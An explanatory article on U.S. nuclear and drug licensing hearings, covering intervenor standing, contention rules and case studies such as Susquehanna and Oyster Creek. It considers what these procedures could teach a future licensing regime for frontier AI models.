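# Licensing hearings and intervenor rights in nuclear and drug approval as models for licensing AI

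## What a licensing hearing is

A licensing hearing is a proceeding in which a government agency takes evidence or argument on whether to permit something that would be unlawful without its permission. Many areas of U.S. law provide for such hearings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds them on reactor licenses, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds them, much more rarely, on drug approvals. Congress required both agencies to offer hearings, but different people are entitled to them at each agency.

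Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. § 2239) governs hearings on reactor licenses. It requires the NRC to "grant a hearing upon the request of any person whose interest ..." and to admit that person to the case. The duty applies when the agency grants, suspends, revokes or amends a license. A family living near a proposed reactor can therefore ask for a hearing while the NRC is still moving towards approving it.

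Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act governs hearings on drug approval. Judge Garcia (2025) explained how it works in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court decision about a jet-lag treatment. The FDA must either approve an application or notify the applicant of an opportunity for a hearing on whether the drug is approvable. Only the applicant gets this offer, and only when the FDA does not approve the application, so a patient who thinks the FDA approved a drug too easily gets no hearing under this provision.

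Opponents of a reactor can contest its approval. The reactor company also has an interest at stake, so it can ask for a hearing if the NRC turns it down. A drug company can likewise contest a rejection, but the drug statute gives outsiders no matching right to contest an approval.

The difference affects which mistakes a hearing is likely to catch. An agency can wrongly grant or wrongly refuse a permission, and people normally demand a hearing only about the kind of mistake that hurts them. The difference also affects who suffers from delay. Opponents of a reactor lose little if a hearing drags on, and may even gain. A drug company contesting a refusal cannot sell the drug for that use while it argues, which gives it a good reason to run another trial instead.

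Several bills in Congress would require federal permission for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither section 189a nor section 505 covers such models, so the drafters of a licensing law would have to decide who may contest the regulator's decisions. If only developers may contest them, hearings will check a regulator that refuses too often but not one that approves too often. If any affected person may, someone must decide who counts as affected by a model used worldwide and how long an objection may delay its release.

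### The vocabulary, from one early case

Most of the legal terms come up in one dispute from the first years of commercial nuclear power. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, gave the Power Reactor Development Company a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The site was Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, thirty miles southwest of Detroit. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, several labor unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property.

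The construction permit was a license, meaning government permission that an activity or product legally requires. FDA approval is also a license, since a company may not market a new drug without it.

Deciding whether this company could build this reactor was adjudication, in which an agency decides one particular case. Rulemaking sets general rules for everyone. The NRC made such a rule in the autumn of 2026, when it rewrote the timetable for all future disputes over licenses (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

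A party has full rights in a proceeding, including the right to submit evidence and to appeal. The company was a party because it had applied. The NRC staff, the agency's own engineers and lawyers, can also be a party, but the agency's hearing rules, in eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* (2026), allow them to stay out of a case. The unions became parties by intervening. An intervenor is a person, group or government, other than the applicant and the agency, that has been admitted as a party.

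An outsider needs standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome, to join a licensing hearing and later to sue. The unions had argued mainly about danger, but in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, AFL-CIO v. United States* (1960), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that they could appeal because the AEC's order threatened them with economic injury. Once in court, they could raise any relevant question of law about the order, even one unrelated to that injury.

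Before any of this reached a court, the AEC held an evidentiary hearing. In such a hearing, the parties present evidence on disputed facts to a decision-maker, who must rule on it. These hearings exist to settle disputes such as whether the reactor would endanger people nearby, as the unions claimed.

The AEC issued its decision upholding the permit on May 26, 1959. Courts generally wait for a final order, the decision that ends a case inside the agency, so that they do not review unfinished work. The AEC had called its document an "Opinion, Final Decision and Order", but it then joined the company in arguing that the order was not final, an argument the court rejected.

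The last term is the petition for review, which a party files to challenge a final order directly in a federal court of appeals, without going through a trial court first. A Justice Department brief cites the statute that gives the courts of appeals exclusive jurisdiction over the NRC's final licensing orders. The unions won at this stage when the court of appeals set the permit aside, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1961. The company therefore kept the permit, which the AEC had first granted five years earlier.

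### How much a hearing has to contain

Lawyers divide hearings into formal and informal. A formal hearing runs much like a civil trial, with witnesses under oath and cross-examination by the parties. In an informal hearing, the decision-maker relies more on written submissions and asks most of the questions. The NRC's rules provide for both. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, the 2026 rule moved licensing of uranium enrichment plants from the formal rules in Subpart G to the more streamlined Subpart L.

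A hearing can also be much less than either. Section 189a also requires the NRC to hold a hearing on every application for a reactor construction permit, even if nobody objects. Congress added this duty in 1957, when members worried that the AEC was promoting nuclear power while also regulating it, and that it did too much of its licensing out of public view. For many years the mandatory hearing served as a check on the staff's finished review. In June 2026 the NRC changed it to a public meeting, run by a facilitator about thirty days after the agency accepts an application. The agency reasoned in its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (Federal Register, 2026) that the Act does not define "hearing" and that, apart from requiring thirty days' notice, Congress left the timing and content open.

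Whether this benefits the public depends on what one wants from a hearing. Under the old format, residents could read the documents but not take part. Now they can speak while the staff still have time to look into the issues they raise. But no one presents evidence to a decision-maker who must rule on it, and the meeting comes too early to test the staff's conclusions. The NRC says a further formal check is unnecessary because the staff already consult the commissioners and an expert committee on reactor safety during the review. Even so, an uncontested application gets no hearing on the finished review.

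In November 2026 the House passed the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, one of six nuclear bills listed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. An online copy of the U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review*, last checked for updates on November 12, still included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's duty to hold a mandatory hearing.

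A licensing bill that requires "a hearing" without specifying what kind leaves the agency to choose between something like a trial and a town hall meeting.

### From filing to court

A reactor application now takes roughly this route, under the June 2026 policy and the hearing rule in force since December 3:

1. The company files, and the NRC dockets the application, meaning that it accepts it for review.
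2. About thirty days later the NRC staff hold the mandatory hearing near the proposed site. This step applies to construction permits, early site permits and combined licenses, which cover both building and operating a plant.
3. The NRC publishes a notice inviting requests for a contested hearing, one in which opponents dispute the application. By Gayed's account they have 60 days in the most complex cases, and 45 or 30 in simpler ones.
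4. A licensing board, usually three judges with legal or technical training whom the NRC describes as independent, decides whether anyone who asked has standing and a contention worth hearing. A contention is a specific, supported objection to the application. If the board admits one, an evidentiary hearing can follow while the staff continue their technical review.
5. The board rules. A party that wants the commissioners at the head of the agency to review the ruling has 20 days to ask.
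6. After the Commission's final order, a party can file a petition for review in a court of appeals.

Holders of a combined license may face one more hearing, after construction. At least 180 days before the company is due to load fuel, the NRC must announce the intended operation. Affected people then have 60 days to request a hearing, which is limited to whether the plant, as built, meets the acceptance criteria in its license. The U.S. Code requires them to show at the outset that the plant fails or will fail at least one criterion, and what that would mean for safety. The NRC may let the plant run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance that the public has adequate protection.

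A drug application has only one point at which a hearing can occur, and it comes late:

1. The company files its application with the results of its clinical trials.
2. The FDA either approves the drug, in which case section 505 provides no hearing for anybody, or sends a complete response letter explaining why it cannot approve the application in its present form.
3. The company revises the application, withdraws it, or asks for the opportunity for a hearing.
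4. If the FDA still refuses, it issues a notice of opportunity for hearing, its formal statement that it proposes to deny approval.
5. The company requests the hearing and submits evidence to justify it. The FDA grants one if it sees a genuine and substantial dispute of fact. If it sees none, it denies the application by administrative summary judgment, that is, without a hearing.
6. The company can file a petition for review of the final order in a court of appeals.

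In both nuclear licensing and drug approval, an agency official or board decides whether to grant a request for a hearing. In 1973, in a case about withdrawing drugs already on the market, the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to refuse hearings to companies whose own papers showed that they could not win. A year later the D.C. Circuit let the AEC require outsiders to show more than an affected interest before admitting them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974). According to Gayed, the NRC expects 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. It expects to grant requests in about 60 percent of those proceedings and to hold evidentiary hearings in about a third of them.

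Vanda Pharmaceuticals' attempt to sell its drug tasimelteon for jet lag shows that the drug route can take much longer than its formal deadlines suggest. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, and any hearing is supposed to start within 120 days of that offer unless the agency and the company agree otherwise. Vanda applied in 2018 and received a complete response letter in 2019. It then met repeatedly with the agency and lost two rounds of internal dispute resolution before it asked for the opportunity for a hearing in June 2022. The FDA issued the formal notice of that opportunity two months later. Vanda requested the hearing that November and eventually supported the request with declarations from five experts. The FDA denied both the application and the hearing on February 29, 2024.

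Vanda argued before the D.C. Circuit that section 505 entitled it to a hearing simply because it had asked for one. In August 2025 the court rejected that argument but agreed that the FDA had acted arbitrarily in refusing a hearing on this record, and sent the case back to the agency. The FDA had still not held a hearing about seven years after the application.

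## Who may intervene in a reactor licensing case

To get a hearing on a reactor license, an outsider must show standing and submit at least one admissible contention. People who live near a plant usually find standing the easier requirement to meet.

Both requirements came up in a 2007 case about the Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The owner, PPL Susquehanna, wanted to renew its operating licenses for another twenty years. Eric Epstein, a PPL customer and shareholder who ran a radiation-monitoring consulting business, asked to intervene and represented himself. Three judges of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board found that he had standing but rejected all five of his contentions and closed the case (*Memorandum and Order*, 2007).

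### The notice and the petition

The notice of the Susquehanna case appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on November 2, 2006, and set a deadline of January 2, 2007. Epstein filed on the last day. A petition has to state the petitioner's interest, how the decision could affect it, and every contention the petitioner wants the board to hear. Before 2004, people could petition first and add their contentions later.

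The applicant and the NRC staff then answer, and the petitioner may reply. According to the eCFR, the rules in force in July 2026 allowed 25 days for the answers and seven for the reply, and required the board to rule within 45 days after that if it held no conference with the parties. The final rule of autumn 2026 sets shorter deadlines and requires more work early in a case, according to *Up & Atom*, a newsletter from the law firm Morgan Lewis. Epstein received his ruling eleven weeks after he filed.

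A petitioner's reply may answer the other side's arguments, but it may not supply basic support that a contention lacked in the original petition. After the deadline, a petitioner may add a contention only if it is based on information that was previously unavailable and is materially different from what was available, and only if it is filed promptly. Petitioners therefore depend almost entirely on their first filing, which they write before the NRC staff have finished reviewing the application.

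### Standing and the fifty-mile presumption

Licensing boards use the federal courts' test to decide who has standing to intervene. The petitioner must allege a concrete injury, actual or threatened, that the license would cause and a favorable decision would probably prevent. The injury must also be of a kind that the Atomic Energy Act or the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, is meant to prevent. The Commission acknowledged in 1976 that the courts' test does not bind it, but adopted the test because it reasoned that people with a stake in the outcome oppose a license more effectively.

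In power reactor cases, licensing boards presume that anyone who lives or often spends time within 50 miles of the plant has standing to contest a construction permit, an operating license or a renewal. That person does not have to prove a separate injury.

Epstein lived about 56 miles away, but he told the board that his work had taken him inside the circle four to six times a week for eight years, and that was enough to give him standing. He did not establish standing for Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group. A group can rely on harm to itself or on the standing of a member, but it must identify that member by name and address and show that the member authorized it to act. Epstein named no members because, he said, the membership list was proprietary.

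Some reactor companies have attacked the presumption, arguing that a serious accident is so unlikely that a neighbor's injury is merely hypothetical. The Commission rejected this argument twice in 2009, according to NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*. It held that the test is whether a release of radioactive material would threaten people at that distance, however unlikely the release. The licensing board in one of those cases, about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, had given a more practical reason. When petitions are due, the only estimate of accident risk is in the company's own application. If neighbors had to show a minimum probability of an accident, they would have to rely on the figures they wanted to dispute.

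States, local governments and federally recognized tribes don't need to show standing when the plant lies within their boundaries, but they still need an admissible contention. A petitioner with standing can raise contentions unrelated to the injury that gave them standing, as long as winning on those contentions could lead to the relief they seek, such as denial of the license.

Boards have also been able to choose to admit people without standing who could help build a sound record. Since 2004 they have been able to do so only if someone else has already qualified for a hearing. In March 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing this route, which it said boards had rarely used, and requiring organizations to hire lawyers (Orrick, *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings*, 2026).

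### What a contention must contain

Section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's rules sets six requirements for an ordinary licensing case. For each contention, the petitioner must:

1. state the specific issue of law or fact in dispute;
2. briefly explain the basis for raising it;
3. show that it falls within the scope of this proceeding;
4. show that it is material, meaning that it bears on a finding the NRC must make before it can act on the application;
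5. state the supporting facts or expert opinions, and cite the sources the petitioner will rely on at the hearing;
6. show a genuine dispute with the applicant, either by citing the passages of the application that are wrong and explaining why, or by identifying something the law requires that the application leaves out.

A board can dismiss a contention that fails any one of these requirements. It must also reject a challenge to the NRC's regulations unless the petitioner obtains a waiver. Someone who thinks a safety rule is too weak has to petition the Commission to change it.

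The scope requirement is especially strict in renewal cases like Susquehanna. The Commission decided that renewal should not reopen everything it had examined when it first licensed a plant. The safety review covers how the company will manage the aging of certain equipment, such as metal fatigue and corrosion. The environmental review focuses on effects that vary from site to site and leaves out those the NRC has already judged to be much the same at all plants, or all plants of one type.

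### Five contentions that failed

The numbers in the last column refer to the requirements above.

| Subject | What Epstein alleged | Why the board rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | PPL had not shown that it could pay for running the plant and eventually dismantling it. | Out of scope, not material, no genuine dispute (3, 4, 6). Renewal applicants need not submit this financial information. |
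| Water | PPL had not dealt with drought, harm to fish, invasive mussels and other river problems. | No genuine dispute (6). He posed questions and did not discuss the sections on water consumption. |
| Population | PPL had ignored the region's aging residents and workforce. | No genuine dispute (6). He raised no issue about aging equipment and challenged nothing in the section on land use. |
| Taxes | PPL had left out the burden that a change in tax assessments placed on local people. | No genuine dispute (6). He contested no specific part of the application. |
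| Emergency plans | Evacuation plans had omitted day-care centers for 24 years. | Out of scope (3) and no genuine dispute (6). NRC rules require no finding on emergency plans at renewal. |

The complaint about finances came too late and in the wrong case. The NRC had offered a hearing in 2000, when PPL Susquehanna took over the licenses and the staff reviewed its finances. Epstein told the board that he had not taken part because he was busy with a parallel case before the state utility commission.

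Epstein's water contention came closer to qualifying for a hearing before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. In December 2006 PPL had told a river authority that it was having trouble measuring how much water it withdrew, mainly because of corrosion and fouling in its intake pipes. Epstein said he discovered this only after he had filed his petition, and the board was willing to consider that the delay might be reasonable. Corroding pipes seem like the kind of problem a renewal review should cover, but he never connected them to a specific failing in PPL's plans for managing aging equipment. The board contrasted his filing with one about the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, in which the petitioners had discussed particular sections of the application, leaks at other plants, and where the site's topography called for monitoring wells.

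### Rewriting the day-care contention

The judges called the evacuation of children from day-care centers "a matter of concern", but they could not admit Epstein's contention about it because the NRC does not examine emergency plans when it renews a license. Epstein had asked them to hold up the renewal until PPL proved that its plans complied with federal rules.

It does examine evacuation when considering whether further measures to reduce the harm from a severe accident would be worth their cost. Applicants must analyze this unless an earlier review has already covered the question for that plant. How fast people can leave affects how much radiation they receive, and therefore how much a safety improvement is worth. In the Pilgrim case, a board admitted a contention that the company had used incorrect evacuation times, economic consequences and weather patterns in this analysis. Epstein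 mentioned the equivalent analysis for Susquehanna and listed its section on evacuation, but he disputed none of the data in it.

A version modeled on the Pilgrim contention might have read:

> PPL's analysis of severe accident mitigation alternatives is deficient because the evacuation times in section E.3.6 do not account for day-care centers that have no assigned transport or relocation center. Realistic times would increase the estimated radiation dose to the public and could justify the cost of improvements that PPL rejected. PPL should correct the times and repeat the analysis.

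This wording identifies a specific error (requirement 1) and gives its basis (2). It concerns an environmental analysis that is open to challenge at license renewal (3) and the NRC needs for its decision (4). Epstein would still have had to attach support (5), such as a list of the centers and an evacuation specialist's estimate of the delay. To show a genuine dispute (6), he would have had to quote the times PPL used and explain why they were wrong. Even with this wording, the contention would have failed if PPL's figures already allowed for the centers, or if the delay was too small to change any result.

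The rewrite would also have achieved much less. Epstein wanted working evacuation plans for small children, but at best he would have won a better calculation, because the environmental statute requires agencies to study significant effects without obliging them to fix what they find. He had also petitioned the Commission to change its emergency planning rules. It refused, but the petition raised enough questions about how local authorities were carrying out the existing requirements that the Commission told its staff to investigate.

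### How the threshold rose

Epstein would have faced a lower bar in 1980. A petitioner then had to set out the basis of each contention with "reasonable specificity", and the board could not ask whether any evidence supported it. People without lawyers got extra leeway. According to the NRC, an intervenor could meet the standard by copying contentions from another reactor's case, and then use discovery (the stage when parties obtain information from each other) and cross-examination to look for supporting facts.

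Pressure to change this grew after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Opponents raised new safety questions at hearings, and utilities worried that finished plants would stand idle until the hearings ended. In 1980 the House Appropriations Committee told the NRC that it was not paying the agency to decide whether nuclear energy had a future, because Congress had already decided that it did. In 1981 the NRC warned that delays could cost billions of dollars.

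Its main example is the Shearon Harris plant, where petitioners proposed 500 contentions. The board admitted 60 for discovery, and the parties litigated about 10 after two years of negotiation. This is a single case, and probably an extreme one, but it shows how much time the old system could spend on contentions that never reached the evidentiary hearing.

Hansell's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for people opposing reactors, called the efforts to restrict intervenors misguided. It quoted a report in which a House committee blamed slow construction on technical difficulties, trouble raising capital and mistakes by utility managers. The NRC cites the same report as evidence that members of Congress were worried about slow hearings. The two readings are compatible, since a hearing could delay a plant already years behind for other reasons.

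Hansell also argued that intervenors found real mistakes. At the Browns Ferry plant, persistent intervenors revealed that the design had one room for spreading electrical cables, although the utility had said there were two. In the Black Fox case in Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a permit that would have let the plant discharge radioactive material three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. These examples show the kind of mistake that could go unraised under a badly designed screening rule, but they don't prove that the loose standard was necessary, because well-prepared petitioners might have raised both points under a strict one.

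B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the NRC's licensing boards, wanted to keep the existing standard for petitions and give judges more power to dismiss meritless claims. He also proposed moving the deadline for contentions to around the time the staff published their safety evaluation. He thought much of the arguing over contentions happened because petitioners had to write them from an incomplete record. The Commission gave judges more power to dismiss contentions but refused to move the deadline, because it wanted to identify disputes early. It also said safety hearings should test the application, not the quality of the staff's work.

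The final rule, issued in August 1989, added the requirements that a petitioner supply facts or expert opinions and show a genuine dispute with the applicant, now the fifth and sixth requirements. The Commission adopted them mainly because boards had spent months or years on claims with little support. Critics replied that it would become "virtually impossible" for the public to get a contention admitted. They also objected that boards would judge a petitioner's evidence before admitting the petitioner to the case, and so before discovery could turn up more. The Commission answered that nobody had to prove a case at this stage. A petitioner only had to identify the facts or opinions already known to support the claim, and a single fact or opinion might be enough.

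That answer works well when the flaw is visible in the application, where anyone with enough time and expertise can find and explain it, but much less well when the evidence is in the company's files. Epstein learned about the corroded pipes only because PPL had mentioned them to another agency.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1990, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, finding that the new standard, combined with restrictions on late filings, did not violate the Atomic Energy Act, the National Environmental Policy Act or the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. In 2004 the Commission extended the strict standard to informal hearings and said that petitioners had generally been able to meet it, but its history of the rule does not include a count of how many did. The NRC's estimate that it will grant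 requests in about 60 percent of proceedings is only a forecast.

### Who pays

A would-be intervenor now has to do much of the expensive work before knowing whether there will be a hearing. It must read the safety and environmental reports closely enough to find a mistake, and many technical claims need an expert to explain what is wrong. Hansell warned as early as 1982 that a case could last several years and require paying for lawyers, expert witnesses, depositions and travel. A petitioner the board rejects has spent money on the petition without becoming a party, and generally cannot challenge the license itself in court.

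The NRC does not help with these costs. In the energy and water spending act for 1993, Congress barred it from using its appropriations for that year or later years to pay intervenors' expenses. Boards also make little allowance for poverty or inexperience. The Commission said in 1981 that having fewer resources than the other parties does not excuse anyone from their hearing obligations. The Susquehanna judges told Epstein that a person without a lawyer would probably be at a disadvantage, and that they could not fill in support missing from his petition.

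Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, runs a Participant Funding Program. Members of the public, Indigenous groups and nonprofit organizations can apply for money to prepare for the commission's proceedings, for example by hiring an expert to review a company's documents. A committee separate from the commission's staff reviews the applications and recommends who should receive funding.

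Similar funding in the United States would make the fifth and sixth requirements easier to meet. With it, Epstein might have hired an engineer to turn his point about corroded pipes into a precise criticism of PPL's maintenance plans. Funding would not have saved his contention about PPL's finances, because the Commission had already excluded that subject from renewal cases.

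## How a licensing board hears and decides a challenge

A licensing board decides only the contentions it has admitted. The staff still decides whether the whole plant is safe enough to license. Once the board has ruled on the last contention, it loses jurisdiction and must close the case. If the board notices a serious problem that no party has raised, it needs the Commission's approval to consider that problem.

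### The judges

In 1962 Congress let the agency replace single hearing examiners with boards of three. One member must know how to run administrative proceedings, and the other two bring technical or other expertise. The agency draws board members from a standing panel of lawyers, physicists, engineers, environmentalists, chemists and economists, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, the NRC's published volumes of decisions. In the first half of 2023 the panel had sixteen judges, seven of them full-time.

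These judges work for the same agency as the staff who appear before them. To keep their roles separate, NRC rules bar staff working on a case from advising the judges privately about the disputed issues, so the staff have to argue openly, like any other party.

The judges are much less independent of the commissioners, who appoint them and can set milestones for their cases and reverse their decisions. Under a 1998 policy, a board that expects to miss one of the Commission's milestones by more than 30 days must explain why in writing. For about two decades, separate appeal boards reviewed licensing decisions, but the Commission voted in 1990 to abolish them. The Commission now reviews decisions itself and can decline to review one.

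### Who has to prove what

The applicant normally carries the burden of proof. An intervenor must first produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The applicant must then show that it more likely than not meets the disputed requirement, so it should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

When a contention concerns safety, the company has to defend its application. When it concerns the environment, the NRC staff have to defend their own environmental study, because the National Environmental Policy Act places its duties on the agency, not the company.

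The staff often support the application by the time of the hearing, so the intervenor faces two sets of lawyers and experts. The 2026 rule may change this somewhat, because the judges may now hear a dispute before the staff have reached a final view.

### Two kinds of hearing

The 2004 rule arranged the NRC's formal procedure, subpart G, and its informal one, subpart L, as follows:

| | Subpart G | Subpart L |
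|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Parties hand over relevant documents. They can also question each other's witnesses under oath before the hearing and send written questions. | Parties hand over relevant documents and name their experts, and the staff supply a file on the application. Parties cannot demand depositions or written answers. |
| Evidence | Witnesses testify under oath, often starting from written testimony. | Parties file written testimony and rebuttals. The judges then usually hold an oral session. |
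| Questioning | The parties' lawyers cross-examine witnesses, and the judges can ask questions too. | The judges ask the questions. Parties can suggest some, but need permission to cross-examine. |

Subpart L applies by default to most proceedings in which a company seeks, renews or amends a license. A board can use subpart G for a contention that depends on whether an eyewitness to a past event is believable, or on someone's motive or intent. A dispute about how fast steel corrodes would go to a subpart L hearing, while an allegation that a supervisor falsified inspection records might justify subpart G.

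An engineer serving as a judge may well ask better questions about corrosion than a lawyer would, but an intervenor who has spent months on the company's documents may know exactly where a witness's account is weak. In a subpart L hearing, the intervenor has to hope that the judges pursue that weakness. The limits on disclosure similarly restrict a party, which can read the documents it receives but cannot make an employee explain them under oath before the hearing.

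### Why the NRC moved away from trials

In the 1950s, the AEC itself insisted that section 189a required formal hearings. It thought sworn testimony and cross-examination would settle complicated safety questions better and give the public more confidence in the answers. A 1961 study found that the AEC also used formal hearings to answer the suspicion that its promotion of nuclear power was distorting its judgment of safety.

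By the time of its 2004 rule, the NRC had reversed its position. It argued that section 189a requires "a hearing" but does not include the words "on the record", which normally trigger the formal procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act (NRC 2004). Supreme Court decisions in 1972 and 1973 had established that when a statute lacks such words, an informal hearing is presumptively enough. The NRC also said that trial procedures were seldom essential to an adequate record and too often made cases long and expensive.

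The agency based this practical argument on its own mixed experience. It had used informal hearings for many licenses to handle nuclear materials since the 1980s, and it admitted that parts of those procedures had also prolonged cases without improving decisions.

The NRC's argument that the law did not require formal hearings had a weak point too. In 1962 and 1978, Congress passed laws that excused the agency from certain formal procedures "notwithstanding" existing law. Opponents asked why Congress would grant an exemption from a requirement that did not exist. The NRC replied that Congress was removing doubt, since the AEC had kept insisting that formal hearings were compulsory. Judges had made comments supporting each side, but had not had to decide the question.

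The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, also left open whether section 189a requires formal hearings. Citizens Awareness Network, an antinuclear group, and other organizations challenged the 2004 rule, and the court upheld it that December in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*. The judges reasoned that the new hearings would be lawful even if section 189a did require formal ones. The Administrative Procedure Act gives parties no general right to discovery, and it entitles them only to the cross-examination needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts".

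Subpart L lets a board permit cross-examination when it is necessary for an adequate record. The NRC assured the court that this test was equivalent to the one in the Act. The court relied on that assurance and warned that the rule could be challenged again if the agency applied it more strictly. Intervenors therefore kept a legal right to cross-examine a witness when the facts cannot be established otherwise, but they have to persuade the board that cross-examination is necessary.

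The decision may also explain how the 2026 rule could move uranium enrichment plants to subpart L, even though a 1990 law requires on-the-record hearings for them. If subpart L satisfies the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency can use it for these plants and still comply with the 1990 law.

Industry lawyers at the firm Orrick wrote in March 2026 that the process had remained formalistic, lengthy and costly in many respects, even though the 2004 overhaul had made it less formal. That spring, the NRC proposed reducing discovery further for all parties.

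### Oyster Creek

The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey was the country's oldest operating commercial nuclear plant when its owner applied in July 2005 to run it for another twenty years. The dispute was over the drywell shell, a steel structure about 100 feet tall and shaped like an upside-down light bulb. It enclosed the reactor vessel and was supposed to withstand the pressure and heat if a cooling pipe broke.

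In the late 1980s, water had leaked against the outside of the shell and corroded it near the base, in an area called the sand bed region. The owner removed the sand, cleared the drains and coated the steel with epoxy. It also measured the thickness of the metal with ultrasound and concluded that the corrosion had stopped. Its renewal application therefore relied on visual inspections of the coating and promised no further ultrasonic measurements in that region. (The owner was AmerGen, which later became part of Exelon. The court used the names interchangeably, and Exelon will do here.)

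Five environmental and citizens' groups, who called themselves Citizens, petitioned to intervene on November 14, 2005, the deadline. They submitted a single contention, that Exelon needed to measure the whole shell periodically. The licensing board admitted it only for the sand bed region.

Exelon began to give ground within weeks. The Third Circuit's *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) sets out the sequence:

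- On December 9, 2005, Exelon committed to one set of ultrasonic measurements in the sand bed region before the renewal period began.
- On April 4, 2006, it committed to periodic measurements there throughout the renewal period.
- On June 20, 2006, it added more measurements during the next two refueling cycles.

Exelon then asked the board to dismiss the contention as moot. The board agreed, because Citizens had complained that measurements were missing and they no longer were. But it allowed Citizens to file a new contention about whether the promised program was good enough.

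Citizens filed it on June 23 with seven criticisms. The board admitted only one, that Exelon would not measure often enough to maintain an adequate safety margin. Citizens also wanted to argue that Exelon had set the minimum safe thickness wrongly and was leaving out some of the thinnest spots. The board rejected both points as untimely because they did not rest on new information. By that reasoning, Citizens should have raised them in November 2005, before the application contained a measurement program for the region. The board also rejected as late the contentions Citizens had tried to add in February 2006, about corrosion on the inside of the shell and in the section below the sand bed.

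Exelon, Citizens and the NRC staff presented witnesses at the evidentiary hearing. On December 18, 2007, the board ruled that Exelon had shown its schedule would maintain the necessary margin. Judge Anthony Baratta agreed with the result but wanted stricter requirements for a three-dimensional structural analysis that Exelon had promised. The Commission sent that question back to the board, which found Exelon's planned analysis sufficient.

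Citizens made several further attempts. In 2008, after the staff raised concerns about a simplified method of calculating metal fatigue, Citizens asked to reopen the record on that issue. The board refused because it saw no significant safety issue and because Exelon had already run a confirming analysis. Citizens also cited an audit by the NRC's inspector general, which had found room for improvement in the staff's reviews of renewal applications. The Commission answered that intervenors could not use a hearing to challenge the quality of staff reviews.

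While the Commission was still considering the case, Exelon reported that an inspection of the shell had found a rust stain and a small area of blistered epoxy. Its application had originally relied on that coating and on visual checks of it. The staff investigated, judged the corrosion rate very small and found no reason to stop the plant from operating. Citizens again moved to reopen the record, and the Commission refused. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented in part because he would have admitted the staff's inspection report as evidence.

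Another dispute was about how certain the NRC has to be. It may renew a license if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the owner will manage the effects of aging. Citizens argued that this should mean 95 percent statistical confidence. The Commission declined to set a number and said the standard called for sound technical judgment, applied case by case. This allows the NRC to consider evidence that is hard to quantify, but it makes it difficult for an intervenor to prove that the evidence falls short.

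The Commission upheld the renewal in 2009, and Citizens petitioned the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states. The judges heard argument in January 2011. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that March, they asked both sides whether it affected the case, and concluded that it gave no basis for overturning the renewal. They ruled against Citizens on May 18, 2011. Their task was to decide whether the agency had acted lawfully and reasonably, not to assess the steel themselves.

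Citizens formally lost almost everything. But Exelon's original application included no future ultrasonic measurements in the sand bed region, and the renewed license included a program of them. The timing suggests that the petition helped, though the staff were reviewing the same application and might have obtained some of these commitments without it. If Citizens did cause the change, it was mostly by filing a well-targeted objection before any witness testified.

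### A contention that succeeded

Intervenors sometimes win a ruling. Crow Butte Resources applied in 2007 to renew its license for a uranium recovery site in Nebraska, and the Oglala Sioux Tribe and other intervenors challenged the renewal. In 2015 a licensing board held two hearing sessions on nine contentions, most of them about geology and groundwater.

In May 2016 the board ruled that the NRC staff had not properly identified the tribe's cultural sites or taken the "hard look" at them that environmental law requires. It ordered the staff to fix both failures. The staff, the company and the tribe eventually agreed on a survey that included four weeks of fieldwork and interviews with tribal elders. The company paid for the survey, and a firm chosen by the tribe helped conduct it. The tribe's lawyer called the arrangement "somewhat of a model" for other cases, and the NRC judges urged the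 staff and future applicants to consider using it.

The intervenors also won a contention about spreading wastewater on land, but the Commission reversed that ruling in 2019. The board closed the case in January 2023. The successful contention led to a much better study of cultural sites but did not stop the company from getting its license.

### Evidence the public cannot see

When a contention depends on trade secrets or a plant's security plans, an NRC board can give parties access to the material under a protective order. The people who see it promise to keep it confidential and use it only in the case, and the board can close the parts of the hearing that cover it. Access to security-related documents has further requirements, including a background check and proof that the person needs the information. Subpart I sets separate procedures for classified information.

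Petitioners need evidence before they become parties, so the NRC's hearing notices can also invite people to request sensitive documents while they prepare their contentions. The staff decide whether each person is likely to have standing and has a legitimate need for the documents. Anyone given access gets extra time to write contentions based on the documents. The procedure helps only people who know, or can guess, that a useful document exists.

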